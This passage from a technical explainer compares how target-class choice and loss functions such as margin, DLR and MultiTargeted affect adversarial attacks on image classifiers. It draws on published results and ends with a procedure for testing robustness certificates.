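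Tariolle and Yger let each attack run untargeted for a few steps, then fixed its target on whichever wrong class was leading. On 100 ImageNet images, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and 10,000 steps per image, the success rates against a ResNet-50 were:

| Target | SimBA | Square Attack with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 81% |
| Random wrong class | 14% | 53% |
| Leading wrong class after a short search | 70% | 94% |

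A fixed target helps only if it is well chosen. The original runner-up was nearly as good as the class chosen after a short search. In a separate comparison using SimBA, the success rate was 79% with the runner-up and 80% with the class chosen after a search. With Square Attack, both targets gave 96%. Taking five untargeted steps before choosing a target raised Square Attack's rate to 99%, a gain of three images out of 100.

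The test shows which targets an attack can reach within a generous limit. Reaching such a target is easier than finding the closest class, and Tariolle and Yger point out that the target only has to be viable. Their method's advantage also disappeared on two networks trained to resist attacks, where attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 steps or failed throughout the search.

### Following the current leader

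The margin loss avoids drift without fixing a target. At each step it raises the score of whichever rival class currently scores highest, so it starts with the runner-up and switches if another class overtakes it. With this loss, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of the images in Tariolle and Yger's longer test, and fixing the target didn't improve that rate. With cross-entropy, fixing the target raised the success rate from 85% to 98%.

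The margin loss also avoids a numerical problem. If we multiply all the classifier's scores by 100, its answer for each image stays the same, but dog's probability for the cat picture falls to about $10^{-87}$. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds that to zero. Every weight in the cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so the search can't move.

This problem once made a defence called defensive distillation look much stronger than it was. Training with this defence makes a network's scores very large, and it reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the scores directly instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every image.

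Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that extreme scaling could in principle disrupt the margin loss too. They therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_A - \max_{j\neq A} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numbers in brackets are ranks. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is −0.67 for the cat picture and stays the same if we multiply all the scores by 100.

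The choice of loss strongly affects the measured robustness. Across 43 networks, the average accuracy under Croce and Hein's version of PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. The networks were the same in each case, so the higher figure for cross-entropy comes from a weaker attack.

But no loss is best for every network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average, although cross-entropy sometimes did better. Using cross-entropy for part of the search and the margin loss for the rest always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone.

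A newer loss changes the balance gradually. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the difference in probability between the leading rival and the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pm} = \max_{j\neq A} p_j - p_A$$

The loss's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, weighted by $p_A$, and the gradient of the leading rival's log-probability, weighted by that rival's probability. For the cat picture these weights start at 0.84 and 0.11, so the search begins by pushing up several rivals. As the leading rival catches up, the weights become equal and the push concentrates on that rival. Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 of the most robust public networks and report that it consistently beat earlier single attacks.

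### How a target can trap the search

An attack aimed at a single rival class fails if that class can't overtake the predicted class within the permitted limit. Suppose the adversary can change one input value by up to 1 in either direction. After a change of $\delta$, cat leads dog by $1 - 0.75\delta$ and fox by $2 + 2.25\delta$. Dog can't overtake cat within the limit, since cat still leads by 0.25 at $\delta = 1$, but fox leads cat by 0.25 at $\delta = -1$.

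Dog is the runner-up, but it can't win. Even at $\delta = 1$, cat is still 0.25 ahead. Fox overtakes cat once $\delta$ is below −0.89. The attacks behave as follows:

- An attack fixed on dog moves to $\delta = 1$ and stops there, wherever it starts. More steps and more starting points make no difference.
- An attack with the margin loss also moves to $\delta = 1$ if it starts from the original input, because dog is the leading rival there. It finds fox only if it starts below $\delta = -1/3$, where fox is ahead of dog. With one random start, the chance of success is 1 in 3, and with two it is 56%.
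- An attack that tries dog and fox separately succeeds every time.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of this kind to motivate the *MultiTargeted* attack, which runs PGD on $z_t - z_A$ for each rival $t$ in turn. In that example, the margin loss is the larger of two straight lines, so it can have a peak at each end of the permitted range, and a search that climbs the lower peak gets stuck. The loss for each rival is a straight line, so it has only one peak.

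The same reasoning proves that if the scores are linear throughout the permitted region and the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), one search per rival always finds the best attack. An attack with the margin loss has no such guarantee, because its result depends on where the search starts.

Gowal and colleagues measured the effect on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When at least one rival class could overtake the correct class, PGD with two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time. When exactly one rival could, it succeeded 92.39% of the time. Robust networks tend to have few reachable rivals, so the margin loss is more likely to miss an attack on the networks that people most want to certify.

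### Trying several targets

Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2016 how much the target matters. They attacked every wrong class and recorded the easiest and hardest targets, along with the average for a random one. The average Euclidean lengths of their perturbations were:

| Data | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
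| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On ImageNet, the network looked three times as robust with a random target as with the easiest one, and seven times as robust when the target was the class it assigned the lowest probability (last column). When Carlini and Wagner counted changed pixels instead, the average rose from 48 for the easiest target to 5,200 for the least likely class.

The CIFAR-10 network classified only 80% of images correctly, and the images it got wrong needed no perturbation, which lowers the average for the easiest target. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random classes per image instead of all 999. Such a sample includes the closest class only about one time in ten, so the true average for the easiest target may be below 0.32.

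*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) also targets the least likely class, but does so to produce "more interesting mistakes", such as a dog labelled as an airplane. Targeting that class makes sense for showing how badly a network can fail, but it is a poor way to estimate the true distance.

Gowal and colleagues tested MultiTargeted in 2019 against ordinary PGD that they had tuned for each network, with the same amount of computation for both. A lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

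| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first network | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small but come from very long searches of 180,000 steps per image. MultiTargeted did slightly worse on MNIST, where the network's scores were far from linear near the test images. In that case, using many random starts helped more than using many targets.

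Target choice can change whether one defence looks better than another. Gowal and colleagues compared a standard ImageNet network with a version that had extra layers for removing noise. The denoising version looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Croce and Hein made several targets a standard part of testing in 2020 with AutoAttack, which researchers still use. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

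- PGD with automatic step sizes and untargeted cross-entropy.
- The same search with a targeted version of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest original scores.
- FAB, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

In their comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR gave a lower accuracy than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 networks. On the main group of 24 CIFAR-10 networks, the typical difference was a little under 3 points. The targeted attack had a slight advantage because it was run nine times per image and the untargeted one five times. On MNIST, untargeted DLR was usually stronger.

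Some differences were much larger. The designers of one CIFAR-10 network had reported 68.7% accuracy under attack. Its measured accuracy was 71.4% under untargeted cross-entropy, 49.4% under untargeted DLR and 37.5% under targeted DLR. Changing the loss lowered apparent robustness by 22 points, and targeting each wrong class lowered it by another 12.

Nine targets cover all the other classes on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. If the closest class has the twentieth-highest score, neither targeted attack aims at it. The other two attacks may still find it, but they aren't guaranteed to.

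### Recent work on choosing targets

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* assumes that the network is almost linear around the image, so it can estimate how far away each class is, as DeepFool does. It uses these estimates to choose targets, instead of taking the nine highest-scoring classes. MALT beat AutoAttack on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks and ran more than five times faster, partly because AutoAttack also runs three other attacks. The result is still good evidence that a short list of targets shouldn't be chosen by score alone.

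Some researchers choose targets by the meaning of the class names. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) calls target selection an often disregarded factor in testing. It uses language models to measure how similar the class names are, then builds a fixed table of targets for every class. Using the same table for every network makes results easier to compare. But the table can't identify the closest class for a particular image, because it doesn't depend on the image or the network's scores.

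Two 2026 publications treat targeted attacks as a separate problem. One of them, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examines whether forcing a chosen label takes a much larger perturbation than causing any mistake. One of its measures averages the risk over all pairs of original and target classes. This average is useful to someone worried about a specific mistake, but a certificate has to hold against the mistake that is easiest to cause.

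*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that examples from targeted attacks usually lie farther from the original image. It also shows cases in which the regions of the original class and a low-ranking target don't touch, because other classes lie between them. An attack on such a target may pass through another wrong class first. A test of a certificate should stop at the first wrong answer, whichever class it is.

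### Where adversarial examples land

The evidence suggests that adversarial examples tend to end up in the top few classes, but it doesn't show that the runner-up is the closest. Aiming at the runner-up would usually be enough if most adversarial examples ended up there.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They used PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack to build adversarial examples on one network and collected the 289,244 that also fooled another. For each one, they checked how highly the second network had ranked the wrong class on the original image. The class was among the top three in 59.6% of cases and the top five in 71.1%.

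The correct class ranks first, so 59.6% of the examples were classified as one of the two highest-ranked incorrect classes. Ozbulak and colleagues don't say how many were classified as the runner-up. These percentages come from their table, which disagrees with their text. The text counts 215,717 top-five examples, which would be 74.6% of the total.

The study also doesn't measure which boundary was nearest. The attacks searched for weaknesses in a different network, and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, far more than most attacks need. Part of the concentration in the top five comes from ImageNet's many similar classes. 84.6% of the examples made from pictures of dogs and related animals moved to another class in the same 130-class group.

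The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked three networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, and recorded how often the new label was the original runner-up:

| Network | DeepFool | Untargeted fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 73.4% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 37.9% |
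| ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 41.1% |

DeepFool moves towards the boundary it estimates to be nearest, so its results suggest that the runner-up is the closest class for about two thirds of images. The fast gradient sign method increases the cross-entropy loss without searching for a nearby boundary, and it reached the runner-up much less often. The class assigned to an adversarial example therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

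Even the DeepFool figures are only a rough guide. DeepFool uses a linear estimate, and on ImageNet its perturbations were almost three times as long as Carlini and Wagner's, at 0.91 against 0.32. With perturbations that long, it may have crossed a boundary other than the nearest. The sample may also be small. All of DeepFool's ResNet percentages are multiples of 1/76, as they would be if Li and colleagues had tested only 76 images. If so, the 65.8% for ResNet-50 is compatible with a true share from about 54% to 76%. The AlexNet figures are also inconsistent, because the shares for second to fifth place add up to 94.7% but the stated total is 97.1%.

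The closest class also depends on what the adversary may change. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, attacked 1,000 handwritten digits, trying every wrong digit as the target and keeping the one that needed the smallest perturbation. They used one attack that could change any pixel and another that could change pixels only in proportion to the ink already there, so it lightened the ink and left the blank background unchanged.

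For pictures of a 9, the easiest target was most often 7 when any pixel could change (42% of cases, against 23% for 4). When only the ink could change, it was most often 4 (63%, against 24% for 7). Removing ink from the top of the loop turns a 9 into an open 4.

The easiest target must therefore have changed for at least 40% of the 9s, although the network and its original scores stayed the same. For those images, any rule based only on the original ranking, such as choosing the runner-up, will be wrong for at least one of the two kinds of perturbation.

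No published study seems to have measured directly how often the runner-up is the nearest class, because that would require the exact distance to every rival, which is rarely possible to compute for a large network. But an attack and a verifier together can settle the question for some images by bounding those distances. If an attack reaches the runner-up at a distance of 0.5 and a verifier proves that every other rival is farther away, the runner-up is the nearest class. If the runner-up is dog, but an attack reaches fox at 0.5 and a verifier proves that dog is more than 0.6 away, the runner-up is not the nearest class. Running both tools on a random sample of images would give lower and upper limits on the share of images whose nearest class is the runner-up, and the gap between those limits would be the share left unresolved.

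### A short testing procedure

To test a certificate, start with images that it covers and use the same norm as the proof. Then:

1. **Attack the right classifier.** A certificate from randomized smoothing covers the smoothed classifier, so each step should use probabilities averaged over many noisy copies. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations per step for networks with random components. Untargeted cross-entropy beat untargeted DLR in all nine of those tests, so it is worth including here.
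2. **Run untargeted searches first.** Use the margin loss and cross-entropy, each from several random starting points. These searches can find a class that no list of targets includes.
3. **Attack the rivals one at a time.** With ten classes, try all nine. With hundreds, combine the highest-scoring rivals with those that DeepFool's linear formula puts closest. Add a few random classes as a check on the list.
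4. **Accept any wrong answer.** Check the label after every step, even in a targeted attack. When the label changes, look for a shorter perturbation that still works, and record its length and class.
5. **Compare the shortest perturbation with the certified radius.** If it is shorter than the radius, the certificate for that image is false. For a smoothed classifier, first confirm the new answer on a large, fresh set of noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, one failure among thousands of images doesn't show that the method is wrong.

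Several results suggest that the targets were badly chosen:

- An untargeted attack finds a shorter perturbation than the targeted ones, or a random target beats a chosen one.
- The image passes through another wrong class before it reaches the target.
- The margin over the target stops shrinking while it is still above zero, and new starting points end at the same value. In the example with dog and fox, the attack on dog always stops with cat 0.25 ahead.
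- The last few targets on the list still break images that the earlier ones didn't. The list is then probably too short, and adding more rivals is likely to lower the measured robustness further.
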